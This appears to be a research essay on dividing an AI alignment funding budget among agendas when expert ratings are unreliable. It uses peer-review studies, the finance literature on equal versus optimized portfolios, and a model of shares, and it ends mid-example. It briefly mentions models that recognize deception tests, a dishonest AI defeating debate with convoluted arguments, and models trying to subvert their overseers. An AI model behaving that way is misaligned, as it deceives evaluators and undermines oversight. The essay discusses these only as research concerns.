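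Experts' opinions of an agenda can also change once results come in. Many interpretability teams had adopted sparse autoencoders, small networks that researchers train to break a model's internal activity into separate features, hoping that people can understand each one. In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than a much simpler method at detecting harmful intent in users' requests, and the team made research on them a lower priority.

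This case is limited evidence about expert judgment. We remember it because a prominent team changed its mind in public, and nobody has counted the agendas that experts backed and still back with good reason. One disappointing application doesn't prove that a technique has no other uses, and the original investment may have been sensible even though the results were disappointing. The reversal does show that an agenda's rating can depend on a practical question that researchers can test.

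### The missing yardstick

Nearly all the evidence so far measures success by citations, publications or benchmark results. Of the 48 studies that Gallo and Glisson reviewed, 69% used publication or citation counts and only a quarter used more than one kind of measure. Lindner and Nakamura reject citations as a measure of scientific impact. They argue that scientists mostly cite papers that help them persuade readers, and that even findings with more than 1,000 citations often fail to hold up.

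The gap between measured results and what funders want is wider in alignment research. A funder wants to reduce the chance of a catastrophe, and a paper can be widely cited without reducing that chance. Benchmark gains can mislead too, because a training method might lower a model's score on a test of deception either by making the model more honest or by making it better at recognizing the test.

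It's tempting to assume that if ratings predict citations, and citations have something to do with value, then ratings must predict value. That doesn't follow when the correlations are weak. If ratings have a correlation a with citations, and citations have a correlation b with true value, the correlation between ratings and true value can lie anywhere in the range

ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

With a = 0.2 and b = 0.5, the correlation between ratings and value can be anywhere from −0.75 to 0.95. The midpoint, 0.1, is correct only if ratings are related to value solely through what citations measure. Experts might do better than that because they understand risks that citations don't reflect, or worse because they favor the kind of work that gets cited.

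We may learn whether an alignment agenda helped prevent a catastrophe too late for the answer to be useful, or never. Suppose the world builds very capable AI systems over the next twenty years and no catastrophe happens. Interpretability might have prevented one, another agenda might have, or the danger might have been smaller than people feared. Nobody can rerun history without one of the agendas to find out. If a catastrophe does happen, there may be no one left to check the experts' ratings.

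Intermediate results are easier to observe. Researchers can hide a flaw in a model and see whether a technique finds it, or check whether a method that worked on one generation of models works on the next. They can also see whether AI companies adopt a method, although companies may prefer whatever is cheap. Forecasts of such results would test the factual part of experts' judgment, which was the largest named source of disagreement among the researchers Baig studied. They wouldn't test whether experts are right about which problems matter.

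### What range of validity is defensible

Any figure for the validity of alignment ratings is an educated guess, and grant reviews provide a starting point. The estimated correlation of 0.19 between NIH scores and citations understates validity because the scores contain reviewer error. The average score from three NIH reviewers has a reliability of about 0.61. Dividing 0.19 by the square root of 0.61 gives a correlation of 0.24 between reviewers' shared judgment of quality and citations.

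Citations are a noisy sign of scientific worth. If they correlate with it at 0.5, and their errors are unrelated to the reviewers' errors, the reviewers' judgments would correlate with scientific worth at 0.24/0.5, or about 0.5. This estimate is generous because reviewers and the scientists who cite papers probably share some biases, such as a liking for famous laboratories, which would make the reviewers look more accurate than they are.

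Alignment experts have a harder task than NIH reviewers because they have less detail to read and must predict outcomes that are further off. The two machine learning experiments found almost no ability to predict results, though both were too small to rule out a moderate ability. But reviewers in many fields can recognize poor work, and there is no obvious reason alignment researchers couldn't. Validity would be negative only if experts' shared mistakes affected their judgments more than their knowledge did. This may have happened when reviewers compared human and AI ideas, but no study has found that it happens generally.

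A validity between 0.1 and 0.5 is defensible for a list that includes both weak and strong agendas, and 0.25 is a reasonable working estimate. Validity should be lower for a shortlist of strong agendas, perhaps close to zero. The table applies the range of 0.1 to 0.5 to a panel of four experts whose average rating has a reliability of 0.5.

| Validity | Correlation between the panel's average and true value | Chance of putting two random agendas in the right order |
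|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.07 | 52% |
| 0.25 | 0.18 | 56% |
| 0.50 | 0.35 | 62% |

At a validity of 0.25, even a panel large enough to average out all rater error would rank only 58% of pairs correctly.

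## How far more raters and discussion raise the signal

A funder who distrusts one expert's rating can collect more ratings or get the experts to talk to each other. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the increase in reliability from adding raters if their errors are independent. The table applies it to single-rater reliabilities of 0.08, which the 412-scientist NIH experiment implies, and 0.2, the rough estimate for O'Brien's survey of research areas. It also shows the reliability if the whole panel shares a fifth of the error variance, perhaps because its members trained together.

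| Raters | One rater at 0.08, independent errors | One rater at 0.08, a fifth shared | One rater at 0.2, independent errors | One rater at 0.2, a fifth shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| 12 | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.48 |
| 30 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.88 | 0.52 |

Averaging more raters' scores shrinks the independent part of their error but not the shared part. If the shared part varies more than agreed quality does, no number of raters can reach a reliability of 0.5. When a single rater's reliability is 0.2, this happens once raters share a quarter of their error variance. When it is 0.08, sharing about 9% is enough.

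A funder can't see this problem in its own table of scores, because shared error looks like agreement. In the last column, two panel members' scores would have a correlation of 0.36. The funder would mistake that for the reliability of one rater and calculate a reliability of 0.87 for a panel of twelve, when the true figure is 0.48. Recruiting raters from different research groups helps. If the twelve came from four groups, each with its own shared error, the reliability would be 0.68.

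The rating procedure can also create shared errors. In September 2026 the software developer Tim Schipper judged eight reports from a weekend AI safety competition, reading seven in one evening. Using a script, he later found that his standard had dropped by three quarters of a level along the way (Schipper 2026, *Eight reports, one bar*). If every expert reads a list of agendas in the same order and relaxes their standard in the same way, the whole panel will score the later agendas too high. Giving each expert a different random order makes most of that error independent.

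### Discussion makes a panel agree with itself

Elizabeth Pier's team ran mock NIH panels that are the best test of discussion, because several panels judged the same applications. *Your comments are meaner than your score* (Pier, Raclaw and colleagues, 2017) describes four panels with 42 reviewers in total. As at NIH, each panel discussed only the half of its applications that the three assigned reviewers had scored best. The panel discussed each one for about 15 minutes, and then everyone present gave it a final score.

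The table shows agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance level.

| | Before discussion, all applications | Before discussion, only those later discussed | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers within a panel | 0.09 | −0.22 | 0.67 |
| Panels with each other | 0.23 | −0.01 | −0.05 |

Carnes and Pier conclude that discussion improved agreement within panels and worsened it between them. The first claim is clearly right. The second compares agreement of 0.23 before discussion with −0.05 after, but the 0.23 covers all 25 applications and the −0.05 covers only those that panels discussed. On the discussed applications alone, the panels already agreed no better than chance beforehand, so discussion did not improve agreement between panels or clearly worsen it.

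Pier and colleagues also report that panels' average scores for the same application were 0.7 points apart before discussion and 1.3 points apart afterward. That comparison has a similar flaw, because only applications with good preliminary scores were discussed. This kept the preliminary scores close together, and nothing similar limited the final scores.

Individual applications show how far apart panels can end up. On NIH's final scale, which runs from 10 (best) to 90, one application got 20 from the first panel, 29 from the second and 50 from the third, and the fourth panel didn't think it worth discussing. Another had a preliminary average of 3.0 in two panels, but the assigned reviewers' final average was 3.0 in one and 5.0 in the other. In the panel that ended at 5.0, all three reviewers had announced a 4, but promptly changed to a 5 after the chair remarked that a 4 was a very good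 score for an application with such serious problems.

Pier and colleagues call such exchanges "score calibration talk" and counted 71 of them. Panels whose members challenged each other's scores more often also changed their scores more often, though four panels are too few to establish a pattern. Other panelists must say so if their score falls outside the range the assigned reviewers announce, which leaves them little room to differ. *Laughter and the Chair* (Pier, Raclaw and colleagues, 2019) describes panelists' scores as anchored to the announced ones. An average of twelve such scores therefore contains far fewer than twelve independent opinions.

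Agreement within a panel can't show whether discussion improved anyone's judgment. Suppose two experts, each with a reliability of 0.2, discuss a list of agendas, and one simply adopts the other's scores. They now agree perfectly, but their scores still correlate at only 0.2 with an outsider's. If they meet halfway instead, they also agree perfectly, and the correlation rises to 0.26, but a funder could have got the same improvement by averaging their original scores. Discussion has added something only if the scores it produces match outsiders' scores better than that average does.

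By this standard, the evidence for open discussion is poor. In TASTE, overall agreement with held-out raters was no higher after discussion than before. Pier and colleagues also cite a Finnish experiment that randomly assigned 30 reviewers to two panels that assessed the same 65 applications. Discussion didn't make the reviews more reliable there either.

### Small groups and private scores

Discussion does better in an experiment that Baig and colleagues cite to support their method. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds* (2018), Navajas and colleagues put general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, to a live audience of thousands. People answered alone and then agreed on answers in groups of five. The average of four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of all the individual answers.

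The researchers compared the answers with the truth, so this was a real gain in accuracy. It may not carry over to alignment. Someone in a group of five may remember the height of a similar building, and the others can recognize that as useful, but no one can know from memory whether debate will work on AI systems that don't exist yet.

The design is still worth copying because the groups never spoke to one another, so one group's mistake couldn't spread to the rest. A funder with twelve experts could form four groups of three and average the groups' scores. It could also check how well the groups agree, which a single meeting of twelve wouldn't allow.

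Baig and colleagues compare their pair discussions to the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), a method for eliciting expert judgments. Experts first research a question and answer it privately. They then see the group's answers, discuss why they differ, and each give a second private answer. A facilitator averages the second answers, so nobody has to reach a consensus or defend a final score in front of colleagues, as NIH reviewers do. Experts using IDEA estimate quantities and probabilities, so the protocol is better suited to judging how likely an interpretability method is to find a flaw that someone has hidden in a model than to rating interpretability in general.

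In the Delphi method, the experts don't meet. In each round they submit ratings and reasons anonymously, read the others' and may revise their own. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran three rounds with 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk. They argue that the method reduces pressure to conform and removes disagreements that come from misunderstood definitions. But anonymous experts can still move toward the majority, so their convergence needs the same check against outsiders. A large panel also doesn't always produce a clear ranking. The two risks rated most severe, dangerous AI capabilities and competition between developers, both averaged 3.49 out of 5 in the final round.

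### Rating arguments instead of agendas

Experts may agree more when asked a narrower question. Cooper and colleagues tested this on 52 of their critiques of short position texts. Four people rated all 52, and two others rated some. The raters then spent seven to eight hours in meetings, instructed to change a rating only for a reason and never just because others disagreed.

On the team's 0-to-1 measure, each person's ratings differed from the group's final average by 0.08 to 0.13 at first and by 0.06 to 0.07 at the end. Only three disagreements of more than 0.3 remained. The raters agreed closely about the strength of one critique while holding opposite views on whether its conclusion was true. This agreement is the best evidence for the team's idea that people can judge an argument without settling the debate.

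But everyone who contributed to the final average had taken part in the discussion, so the convergence doesn't show that an outside group would agree. Much of the gain may not have required discussion. The main rater, Emery Cooper, rechecked nearly all of her ratings before seeing anyone else's. That alone reduced their distance from the final average from 0.12 to 0.08, although some of her first ratings had used an older rubric. A funder could ask every expert to rate the list again a few days later, which is much easier to arrange than a meeting.

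To judge an agenda this way, a funder would list the main arguments for and against it and ask experts about each one. For example, one objection to the debate agenda is that a dishonest AI system could build an argument so long and complicated that its opponent can't find the flaw. Experts could rate how strong this objection is and how much of the agenda would fail if it were correct. Averaging over several arguments would cancel some of an expert's errors, as averaging over several experts does. It wouldn't cancel the bias of an expert who likes debate and underrates every objection to it.

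The list of ratings doesn't give a verdict by itself. Someone must choose the arguments and decide how much each one counts, and one fatal objection may outweigh ten good points. Rating some objections also requires answering the disputed question. For example, to rate the objection that debate won't work on systems smarter than their judges, a rater has to forecast whether debate will work. Cooper and colleagues had the same problem with critiques that simply rejected a position's main premise.

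Rating the arguments is therefore most useful for finding out where experts disagree. If they agree that an objection would be fatal if true but disagree about whether it is true, the funder knows what to test. The method has no proven advantage over an ordinary rating when the funder needs a score for dividing a budget.

### AI models as extra raters

AI models could supply thousands of ratings at almost no cost. In August 2026, Baig and colleagues reported that the models they tested on TASTE chose the researchers' preferred proposal in about 41% to 60% of pairs, when guessing would give 50%. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored about 60%, but with only 92 pairs the confidence interval is roughly 50% to 70%. None of the other models did detectably better than guessing, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best on general tests of AI agents.

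A model that gets 60% of the benchmark's pairs right would probably do little better than chance on random pairs from a full list, because the benchmark keeps only the easier pairs, on which held-out researchers scored 77%.

Some of the models' errors came from dwelling on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, which the rubric told raters not to do. Models did this when both proposals answered the same question. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs that came from different questions, which implies that it got only about a quarter of the other 18 right. Hiding the question improved models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points. Swapping the order of the two proposals could also change a model's stated probability by up to 25 points.

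The comparison with humans isn't quite fair, since the researchers who produced the labels had discussed the proposals and the models hadn't. In an online exchange, Baig and colleagues accepted that it might be fairer to say that models did worse than pairs of researchers who had discussed the proposals. More thinking helped Fable 5, which scored 48% at its lowest effort setting and 60% at its highest, but most models didn't consistently benefit.

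Models do better at designing research than at choosing what to research. *TasteVal* (2026) reports that the best model beat human experts at designing experiments for a fixed problem. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. An agenda's rating depends heavily on the choice of question, so a model's skill at design is weak evidence of its value on a funder's panel.

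Models may do better at judging arguments. In Cooper's test, GPT-5's ratings differed from the final average by 0.17, slightly more than the 0.13 for the least accurate human's first ratings. Models have improved a lot since GPT-5's release in 2025.

Models won't count as many raters, however good they become. Running one model thirty times removes its random variation but keeps its biases, and models trained on similar data probably share many errors. Training them on experts' ratings could add the experts' mistakes. When Baig and colleagues showed models examples of researchers' preferences, the models often just noted which techniques each researcher liked. For now, a funder could use models to catch misreadings and missed earlier work, which caused about a quarter of the disagreements in TASTE, and leave the scoring to people.

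### The cost of a reliability of 0.5

If raters' errors are independent, a reliability of 0.5 takes (1 − r)/r raters, where r is the reliability of a single rater. That is four raters when r is 0.2, twelve when it is 0.08 and nineteen when it is 0.05.

The time each rating takes varies more than the number of raters. The researchers in TASTE spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion. The organizers of the competition that Schipper judged told judges to allow 20 to 30 minutes per report. An expert who reads a few papers and the main objections before rating an agenda might need two hours. The table gives the total expert hours for a list of ten agendas.

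| Time per rating | Four raters (r = 0.2) | Twelve raters (r = 0.08) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 7 | 20 |
| 25 minutes | 17 | 50 |
| 2 hours | 80 | 240 |

At a guessed rate of $200 an hour, 240 hours would cost $48,000, or about half a percent of a $10 million budget. The experts' time is scarcer than the money, since they could be doing alignment research instead, but 240 hours is only six weeks of one person's work.

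On these figures, twelve ten-minute ratings are as reliable as four careful ones and take two hours per agenda instead of eight. But experts with only ten minutes may repeat what the community already thinks. They would then share the same errors, and adding more raters would do little to reduce them.

Half an hour of discussion among four experts takes two expert hours, which could instead go to a careful rating by a fifth expert. If r is 0.2, the fifth rating would raise reliability from 0.50 to 0.56. No study of research proposals has shown that discussion raises it as much.

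Once the reliability of the panel's average reaches 0.5, further ratings soon stop being worth the time. Going from four careful raters to eight would take another 80 hours for the ten agendas. If validity is 0.25, this would raise the correlation between the panel's average and the true value of the research only from 0.18 to 0.20. The experts might achieve more by spending those 80 hours on an experiment to settle one of their factual disagreements.

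## When an equal split beats following the estimates

On current working estimates, a panel of four experts puts only about 56% of random pairs of agendas in the right order. Investors similarly have to choose among stocks or funds with only noisy estimates of what each will earn. Finance researchers have tested whether investors would do better to ignore those estimates and put the same amount into each option.

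### Fourteen rules against 1/N

*Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009) compared an equal split (1/N) with 14 other rules for dividing money among assets. The standard rule, which Harry Markowitz published in 1952, picks the mix with the best trade-off between return and risk, based on estimates of each asset's average return and how the assets' returns move together. Most of the others refine it to reduce the effect of errors in those estimates. None of the 14 consistently beat the equal split across seven sets of monthly returns.

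An early draft, *1/N* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2006), shows how much the errors reduce performance. It reports Sharpe ratios, which divide an investment's average return above that of a safe asset by how much its returns fluctuate. On data for sectors of the US stock market, 1/N had a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.19. Markowitz's rule would have reached 0.38 if investors had known the true averages in advance. With only the estimates available at the time, it reached 0.08.

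DeMiguel's team also calculated how much data Markowitz's rule needs before an investor should expect it to beat 1/N. It needs around 3,000 months (250 years) with 25 assets and about 6,000 months with 50. Investors typically use 60 or 120 months of data.

The main difficulty is estimating average returns. Suppose an asset earns 8% a year on average and its yearly returns have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. With ten years of data, the standard error of the estimated average is 20/√10, or about 6.3 points, which is nearly as large as the average. Reducing the standard error to one point would take 400 years of data.

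An optimizer makes these errors worse because it puts the most money on the assets that look best, and those tend to be the ones with estimates that are too high. DeMiguel and colleagues give an example with two assets that both really earn 8% a year with a volatility of 20%, and whose returns have a correlation of 0.99. The best division is half and half. But if the investor estimates 9% for the first asset, Markowitz's rule recommends putting 635% of the money in it and −535% in the second. (The investor borrows the second asset and sells it to buy more of the first, which is called short selling.)

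These weights are easy to check. For two equally volatile assets with estimated returns m₁ and m₂ and correlation c, the weights are proportional to

m₁ − c·m₂ and m₂ − c·m₁

With estimates of 9 and 8, these come to 1.08 and −0.91. Dividing each by their sum, 0.17, gives the two percentages. The investor expects to earn about 14% but earns 8%, while volatility rises from 20% to 26%.

A funder who puts everything on the top-rated agenda makes a milder version of this mistake. In the earlier example of four experts whose average has a reliability of 0.5, the top-rated of ten agendas typically scores about 1.1 points above the list's mean, and about half of that lead is rater error.

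### Replies from finance

Finding that no rule is consistently better than 1/N is a weaker result than finding that 1/N always wins. One rule in the 2006 draft, which minimizes risk without using average returns or allowing short selling, had a higher Sharpe ratio than 1/N on four of the six datasets reported, though the difference was rarely statistically significant.

*In Defense of Optimization* (Kritzman, Page and Turkington, 2010) argues that 1/N beat optimized portfolios in some tests because of poor estimates, not because of the optimizing. Those tests used returns estimated from short, recent samples, which often produced implausible expectations. An estimate based only on a bad decade for stocks, for example, will predict more losses. Kritzman's team found that with simple but plausible inputs, optimized portfolios usually beat equal ones. They defended that conclusion again in a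 2025 article with the same title.

In *It's All in the Timing*, Kirby and Ostdiek (2012) objected that the original comparison focused on portfolios with large estimation errors and extreme trading. They found that optimization often beat 1/N, although trading costs could erase the gain. They also designed two simpler rules, one that favors less volatile assets and one that favors assets with a better return for their risk. Both require little trading and beat 1/N even when trading costs are high.

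The most useful reply for a funder comes from Tu and Zhou (2011), in *Markowitz meets Talmud*, who mix 1/N with an optimized rule. (The title refers to an ancient rabbi's advice to divide one's wealth into thirds.) An equal split ignores the data, so it has no estimation error, but it is almost never the best division. Let B be the expected loss from that, and V the expected loss from the optimized rule's errors. The best share to put on the optimized rule is

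B / (B + V)

If the two losses are equal, the investor should split the money evenly between the two rules, and the expected loss is half that of either rule alone. If the optimized rule's loss, V, is nine times the 1/N rule's loss, B, the optimized rule should get only a tenth of the money, and the expected loss is 10% smaller than with 1/N alone.

In one of Tu and Zhou's simulations, with 25 assets and 120 months of data, an equal split (1/N) had a risk-adjusted return of 3.85%, compared with −81% for Markowitz's rule. A refined rule by the economist Philippe Jorion returned −7.85% on its own but 5.79% when mixed with the equal split. Estimates that are too poor to follow alone can therefore still improve on an equal split when combined with it. The formula for mixing them assumes that the optimized rule is right on average, so it doesn't protect a funder from mistakes that all the experts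 share.

A funder with a panel of experts is more like an investor with some forecasting skill. *In Defense of Portfolio Optimisation* (Allen, Lizieri and Satchell) found that even modest forecasting ability makes optimization substantially better than equal weights, and that a skilled forecaster gains from having more assets. DeMiguel's team had found that optimization does best with few assets, because there are fewer estimates to get wrong. A longer list of agendas therefore helps a funder only if the experts know something about the added ones.

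Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark*, repeated the 2009 comparison with data up to 2023, which include the financial crisis and the pandemic. Again no rule beat 1/N on every dataset, though more rules than in 2009 beat it on at least one. Markowitz's rule had a Sharpe ratio of 0.42 against 0.19 for 1/N on one dataset, but only 0.06 against 0.22 on another. Letting the rules use all the earlier data didn't produce a consistent winner either. Kritzman's team claims only that optimization usually beats 1/N, so both findings can be true. An investor who can't tell in advance whether optimization will work on their data has a good reason to stay near 1/N.

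Equal weights also do well in psychology, but there they support a different policy. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Robyn Dawes showed that adding up a few well-chosen predictors, such as a student's grades and test scores, often forecasts about as well as a formula with carefully fitted weights. It also tends to beat experts who combine the same information in their heads. Dawes gave equal weight to the predictors, not to the candidates. This gives a funder a reason to count each expert's score equally, or to weight importance and tractability equally, and then favor the agendas that score highest.

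### What carries over to research agendas

In DeMiguel and colleagues' simulations, following the estimates beats an equal split when investors have a long record to learn from, there are few assets, and the best possible portfolio is much better than an equal one. Alignment funders have no record to learn from. If estimates from ten years of returns can't reliably beat an equal split, estimates from one round of expert opinions seem even less likely to.

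That is a strong argument against putting everything on the top-rated agenda, but a much weaker one against giving somewhat more to the agendas experts prefer. The worst failures in finance came from short selling and borrowing, and a funder can't give an agenda a negative grant. In the 2006 draft, refined rules that allowed short selling did much worse than those that forbade it.

Stocks also have prices, and when investors expect a company to do well, they bid up its shares until they are no longer a bargain. Choosing badly among stocks therefore costs less than one might think. Most of the assets in these tests were also portfolios, which, as Gelmini and Uberti note, made their risks more alike. The finance tests of 1/N therefore covered cases where an equal split gives up little. No market evens out the value of research agendas, and if they differ as widely as Karnofsky thinks philanthropic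 projects do, an equal split among them gives up far more.

Diminishing returns are a separate reason to spread the money. An investor can put $10 million into one large company without noticeably changing what each dollar earns, but the same sum could fund all of an agenda's best projects and available researchers.

But very small grants may achieve nothing. Dividing $10 million equally among the 105 research areas on O'Brien and colleagues' list would give each about $95,000, less than half the $200,000 guessed earlier for a year of an experienced researcher's work. The experts in that survey judged whether $10 million would bring progress in a single area, so a funder can't infer from their ratings what a hundredth of that would do.

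For some areas they doubted that even $10 million was enough. Work on controlling who can access a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, averaged 4.75 out of 5 for importance but only 2.75 for tractability. O'Brien's team suggests that such security problems need larger programs over more years. A funder with $10 million would have to leave out many areas, using either ratings or a lottery to decide which.

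### The list decides the shares

An equal split still depends on what counts as an agenda. O'Brien and colleagues group their 105 areas into 20 categories of three to seven areas each. A funder could give the same amount to every area or to every category.

| Category | Areas | Share if every area gets the same | Share if every category gets the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability and transparency | 7 | 6.7% | 5% |
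| Fairness | 6 | 5.7% | 5% |
| Scalable oversight, including debate | 5 | 4.8% | 5% |
| Cooperative AI | 3 | 2.9% | 5% |

With $10 million, cooperative AI would get about $286,000 in the first case and $500,000 in the second. The first method would also give more to fairness than to scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems on tasks that people can't easily check. A funder worried about AI takeover would probably want the reverse, and might leave fairness off the list. That would be a much larger judgment about value than moving an agenda from 5% to 7%.

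Experts shaped this list before anyone rated it. O'Brien and colleagues started from a published review of open problems and consulted about 15 specialists, who suggested additions, removals and changes. The team acknowledges that its own choices may have introduced bias. Respondents then suggested 16 more research directions. If the funder added all 16 and none were in interpretability, that category's share would fall from 6.7% to 5.8%.

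Errors in listing agendas probably aren't random. People make finer distinctions in fields they know well, so popular fields are likely to have more entries, and an equal split would favor them. If researchers knew that funders split money equally, they would also have a reason to present one agenda as three.

A funder can reduce the problem by grouping entries that would succeed or fail together. The least-risk rule from finance does this automatically. Suppose a portfolio has three equally volatile assets, two that almost always move together and one that is independent. 1/N puts two thirds of the money in the pair, while the least-risk rule puts about half there. For alignment, the funder could ask experts which agendas rely on the same assumption, such as that researchers will be able to read a model's goals from its internal activity. Experts could answer without judging how good each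 agenda is, but nobody has tested whether they would agree more on these answers than on ratings.

A funder could also easily check an equal split by calculating the shares from two independently written lists of agendas. If an agenda gets three times as much from one list as from the other, the funder is relying on whoever wrote the list as much as it would have relied on a panel.

### Evidence on spreading research money

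Science policy researchers have long debated whether to give large sums to a few scientists or smaller sums to many. Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen (2020), in *Concentration or dispersal of research funding?*, screened 3,567 articles and examined 92 closely. The arguments they found leaned strongly toward spreading the money. Many of the empirical studies also found that as grants get larger, research performance levels off or grows more slowly than the funding.

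This evidence supports the assumption of diminishing returns, but mostly for individual scientists and research groups, whose performance is usually measured by publications and citations. A second large grant to one laboratory may add little because its leader has no time to supervise more people, but the same money could start a new laboratory on the same agenda. Returns should therefore diminish more slowly for an agenda than for a laboratory, until the agenda runs short of capable people or good ideas.

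Vaesen and Katzav (2017) examined a more radical policy, in which every qualified researcher gets an equal share of the funding and nobody reviews proposals. Critics had objected that the shares would be too small to be useful. Vaesen and Katzav used government research budgets in the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the United States to calculate that researchers could, on average, employ as many PhD students and postdocs as before, with money left for travel and equipment.

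Their calculation answers the objection about small shares for those countries, but it doesn't show that the resulting science would be better. It also divides money among people rather than agendas. Equal shares for all alignment researchers would give the most money to the agendas where most of them already work, which is close to the opposite of an equal split among agendas.

### How unequal the present division is

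The *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* estimates the number of full-time-equivalent staff that many of its entries had in late 2025.

| Line of work | What the researchers do | Estimated staff |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative alignment | Adjust models through training so that their outputs improve | over 500 |
| Reverse engineering | Work out which computations a trained network performs | 100–200 |
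| Sparse coding | Break a model's internal activity into separate features | 50–100 |
| Control | Get useful work safely from models that may be trying to subvert their overseers | 5–50 |
| Natural abstractions | Develop a theory of how concepts form and whether different minds share them | 1–10 |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | Define mathematically what agents are and what aligning them means | 3 |

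The 14 interpretability entries add up to between 384 and 934 people. The eight theory entries that have an estimate add up to between 14 and 73. Some people probably appear in more than one entry, so these totals are too high, but double counting is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

The individual figures are very rough. The reviewers spent about two hours on each entry and used only public information, and several of their ranges span a factor of ten. They describe the figure of 500 for iterative alignment as true only "in some sense", and they give no estimate for debate or agent foundations.

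The division is also poor evidence of what experts think the work is worth. Most iterative alignment happens in the teams that turn AI companies' raw models into products, and companies would pay for much of it even if they had no interest in preventing catastrophes, while theory has no such commercial demand. In AE Studio's survey, alignment researchers did rate theoretical work lower, so opinion may explain part of the gap, but a field's size also depends on commercial demand and how easy it is to hire people.

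If agendas already differ this much in size, a funder that wants an equal split could either divide its own money equally or try to make the field's total effort more equal. At $200,000 per person, $1 million pays for five researchers for a year. They would increase the number of people working on iterative alignment by 1%, but would take the learning-theoretic agenda from three people to eight.

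If progress grows with the square root of the number of researchers, and the two agendas are otherwise equally promising, the next researcher adds √(500/3), or about 13, times as much to the smaller one. Iterative alignment would have to be at least 13 times as promising to justify giving it the next dollar. This calculation assumes that good people are available to work on the smaller agenda. Very few researchers may know the mathematics it requires, and training more takes years, so a funder should ask how many people could be hired to work on it before giving it a full share.

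## From a measured signal to a division of the budget

Tu and Zhou's simulations with stocks showed that poor estimates can improve on an equal split if they only partly determine how the money is divided. How far a funder should follow expert ratings depends on how reliable they are, how much the agendas differ in value and how quickly returns diminish. A simple model quantifies all of these.

### A model of the split

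Suppose a funder divides a budget among many agendas, and each agenda's progress equals its value times the natural logarithm of the money it gets. Each doubling of an agenda's money then adds the same amount of progress, so increasing it from $1 million to $2 million helps as much as increasing it from $2 million to $4 million. The progress from one more dollar is proportional to the agenda's value divided by the money it already gets.

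Agendas probably differ in value by multiples, so the model uses a bell curve with standard deviation s for the natural logarithm of value. If s is 1, an agenda one standard deviation above the middle is worth about 7 times as much as one the same distance below. If s is 2, the ratio is about 55. Nobody has measured s for alignment. Karnofsky's view that philanthropic projects differ enormously suggests 2 or more, while a shortlist of similar agendas might have an s below 1.

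The funder has a panel's average rating of each agenda, converted into an estimate of log value. The reliability of that average is r. For now, we assume that the panel's errors are purely random, so validity is 1.

The funder first shrinks each rating toward the mean, since on average only a fraction r of an agenda's lead is real. The best estimate of log value is

mean + r × (rating − mean)

To find the best split, imagine moving one dollar at a time to wherever it would do more good. The moves stop helping when the next dollar has the same expected effect everywhere, which means that expected value divided by spending is the same for every agenda. Each agenda's share should therefore be proportional to its expected value given its rating. An agenda with twice the expected value gets twice the money. (The uncertainty left after shrinkage raises every agenda's expected value by the same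 factor, so it cancels out.)

### How far to tilt

After shrinkage, the estimates of log value have a standard deviation of s√r. An agenda rated one standard deviation above average should therefore get

exp(2s√r)

times as much as one rated the same distance below, where exp(x) is e to the power x.

An equal split makes less progress than this, and we can express the loss as money. If m is an agenda's expected value and M the average of m over the list, the best split beats the equal split by the sum of m × ln(m/M). On a long list, that comes to s²r/2 times the total expected value. Multiplying the whole budget by a factor F adds ln F times the same total. An equal split therefore needs

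exp(s²r/2)

times the budget to match the best split.

| Reliability of the average rating | Best ratio, s = 1 | Extra money an equal split needs, s = 1 | Best ratio, s = 2 | Extra money an equal split needs, s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 1.8 | 4% | 3.1 | 17% |
| 0.2 | 2.4 | 11% | 6.0 | 49% |
| 0.5 | 4.1 | 28% | 16.9 | 172% |

Dividing the budget equally sacrifices little value when ratings are unreliable and agendas are similar, but it sacrifices a lot when agendas differ widely, even if r is only 0.2.

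A funder who takes the ratings at face value makes the opposite mistake. Raw ratings have a standard deviation of s/√r on the log scale, which is 1/r times the best value. If the logarithms of the funder's shares have a standard deviation of b and the best value is a, the funder needs exp((b − a)²/2) times the budget to match the best split. An equal split has b = 0, so face-value shares do worse than equal ones when b is more than twice a. For face-value shares b is a/r, so this happens when r is below 1/2.

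In the studies of independent reviewers, the reliability of a single expert's ratings has always been well below 1/2, and a panel of four barely reaches 1/2 under favorable assumptions. So a funder who won't shrink the ratings toward the mean would usually do better to ignore them.

Imperfect validity weakens the signal further. If q is the validity, now measured against log value, then q²r replaces r in the formulas for the best ratio and for the loss from an equal split. The next table shows the results for a panel whose average has a reliability of 0.5, using the range of validity that seemed defensible for alignment.

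| Validity | Best ratio, s = 1 | Extra money an equal split needs, s = 1 | Best ratio, s = 2 | Extra money an equal split needs, s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.2 | 0.3% | 1.3 | 1% |
| 0.25 | 1.4 | 1.6% | 2.0 | 6% |
| 0.50 | 2.0 | 6% | 4.1 | 28% |

At the working estimate of 0.25, an equal split wastes very little unless agendas differ enormously. The ratings are still worth collecting, because 1.6% of a $10 million budget is about $160,000, ten times the cost of 80 hours of experts' time at $200 an hour.

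### Five agendas, three splits

Suppose a funder has $10 million and one expert rates five agendas. The expert's ratings have a reliability of 0.2, and s is 1. The table gives each rating in standard deviations from the mean, and each value as a multiple of agenda C's value.

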